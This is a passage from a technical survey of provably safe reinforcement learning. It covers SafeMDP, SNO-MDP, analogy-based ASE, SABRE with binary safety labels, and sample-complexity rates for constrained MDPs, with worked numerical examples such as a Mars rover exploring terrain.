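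SafeMDP repeatedly visits the most uncertain certified state whose measurement might enlarge the certified set, taking the shortest certified path. It stops when all such states have intervals narrower than ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, the rover never enters an unsafe state, and the number of measurements until it has found the whole safely reachable region, to accuracy ε, is at most of order

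β · Γ · |R| / ε²

Here |R| is the number of states that a perfectly informed rover could reach by such safe expansions, Γ is the information gain, and β sets the squared width of the intervals. The formula counts measurements, not moves, and the rover may travel a long way between measurements. The guarantee also covers only the states that the rover can reach by expanding gradually. The rover won't discover a safe plateau behind a band of unsafe ground, much as SLUCB-QVI can't cross a gap in the action set.

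The prescribed β makes the rover extremely cautious. After t measurements, β includes the term 300·Γ·log³(t/δ), so for Γ = 10, δ = 0.05 and a million measurements, the interval extends about 3,800 standard deviations on either side of the estimate. In their experiment, Turchetta and colleagues set β to 2, which narrows this to about 1.4 standard deviations and is meant to ensure safety in each iteration separately rather than over the whole run. On a 120-by-70-metre map of real Martian terrain, the rover explored more than 80 percent of the safely reachable area in 525 iterations without an unsafe move. Without the requirement to return, the rover soon got stuck.

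SafeMDP ignores reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Wachi and Sui, 2020) adds a second stage that optimizes it. The paper's algorithm, SNO-MDP, first expands the certified set as SafeMDP does, then maximizes an optimistic estimate of discounted reward inside that set. With high probability, it is safe at every step and near-optimal on all but t* steps, where t* has the same form as the bound above multiplied by the time needed to travel between distant states. Unlike the sample complexity for an output policy, t* counts the steps on which the learner may not be near-optimal.

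The accuracy in this theorem is

V_max · (Δ^g + Σ/R_max)

where R_max is the largest reward per step, V_max the largest possible discounted total, Δ^g the accepted probability of a safety failure, and Σ the uncertainty about reward that remains at time t*. With a discount factor of 0.99 and R_max = 1, V_max is 100, so Δ^g = 0.05 alone contributes an error of 5. Reducing Δ^g to 0.001 cuts this to 0.1 and widens the intervals only slightly. Σ is harder to control, because it depends on how long the first stage lasted. The benchmark is the best policy within the region that gradual expansion can certify, which may be worse than the best safe policy.

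Exploring parts of the safe region that offer little reward wastes time, so Wachi and Sui add an early-stopping test. The learner assigns the lowest plausible rewards to certified states and the highest plausible ones to states that might still turn out to be safe. If the best plan under these assumptions stays inside the certified set, further safety exploration can't lead to a better one. Stopping earlier generally leaves a larger Σ, which weakens the accuracy guarantee. In a Mars simulation, with reward scaled so that a fully informed rover earns 1, SNO-MDP earned 0.49 without the test and 0.78 with it, while SafeMDP earned 0.34. A variant that weights uncertain states by their probability of being safe reached 0.81 but has no guarantee on reward. None of the methods took an unsafe action.

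### Analogies and yes-or-no feedback

Both algorithms require the outcome of each move to be known in advance. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter, 2020; AISTATS 2021) drops this assumption and allows random transitions. Its learner knows which state-action pairs are immediately dangerous, because they have negative reward, but has to find out which harmless-looking ones lead to danger later.

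The example used to explain the ASE algorithm is a tightrope walker who practises on a rope a few feet off the ground. A step has the same effect on both ropes, so the walker can learn on the low rope what would happen on the high one. ASE receives a map that matches each next state of one state-action pair to an analogous next state of another, and a bound on how much the two sets of transition probabilities differ under this matching. It plans an optimistic route to the goal but follows it only after showing that the route is safe. Until then, it practises on safe state-action pairs that are analogous to those not yet shown to be safe.

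Analogies alone can't rule out a rare fall, so the polynomial bound in Roderick and colleagues' definition also depends on the smallest non-zero transition probability. If the learner has a positive lower limit on this probability, falls can be ruled out with high confidence after enough trials without one.

ASE also starts from a known safe set and must always be able to return to it. With probability at least 1 − δ, it has two guarantees. It never takes a dangerous action, however long the run, and the number of steps on which it is more than ε worse than the best safe policy is polynomial in the size of the problem, 1/ε, the inverse of the minimum probability and the time needed to travel between states. Roderick and colleagues require safety over the whole run because, with only a separate guarantee for each step, the chance of staying safe shrinks as the run gets longer. If each step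 is safe with probability 0.999, the chance of 10,000 safe steps in a row is about 1 in 22,000.

Bennett, Misra and Kallus (2023), in *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, replaced numerical costs with yes-or-no safety labels. The learner can ask an expert whether an action in a given state is safe without taking the action. Their method, SABRE, uses an existing exploration algorithm to explore regions where the labels so far don't determine which actions are safe. Under their assumptions, it takes no unsafe actions during training and returns a near-optimal safe policy with high probability. Well-chosen questions can keep the number of labels small. For example, if a vehicle has 1,000 speed settings and is safe up to some unknown one, repeated halving finds the limit in about ten questions.

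Later work on zero violation includes LSVI-NEW (2023) and NCS-LSVI (2025), which also handle random transitions. But they infer the safety of untried actions from linear features instead of analogies or labels, and their regret bounds cover episodes that end in a reset.

### The rates under an expected budget

For a budget on expected total cost, the sample complexity is much better understood. Liu, Li and Yang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, give two rates for finite problems:

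K = Õ( SAH³/ε² ) if the output policy may exceed the budget by ε

K = Õ( SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) ) if it may not exceed the budget at all

The first rate matches the lower bound for unconstrained problems. In the second, ζ is the margin in Slater's condition, and the rate matches a lower bound that holds even for a learner that can query a simulator in any state. With 10 states, 5 actions, 10 steps and ε = 1, the first rate gives 50,000 episodes, while the second gives 5 million for ζ = 1 and 500 million for ζ = 0.1. Even at the second rate, the guarantee of no violation applies to the policy the learner returns, not to the episodes it plays to find it.

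The factor H²/ζ² comes from tightening the constraint. The learner can lower the budget by a small amount ε' and solve the relaxed problem to accuracy ε', so that the output stays within the original budget. By the mixing argument used for OptPess-LP, lowering the budget reduces the achievable reward by at most about Hε'/ζ. Keeping this loss below ε requires ε' = εζ/H, and substituting this ε' for ε in the first rate gives the second.

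The strict rate doesn't help with a per-step limit, because rewriting the limit as a budget of 0 on the excess makes ζ equal to 0. The relaxed rate doesn't contain ζ. If its proof also works when the learner averages the noisy costs before estimating the excess, a learner that knows its reward function could find an ε-optimal and ε-safe policy in about SAH³/ε² episodes. That would be lower than SRF-UCRL's bound by a factor of about SH and would match the lower bound for unconstrained problems.
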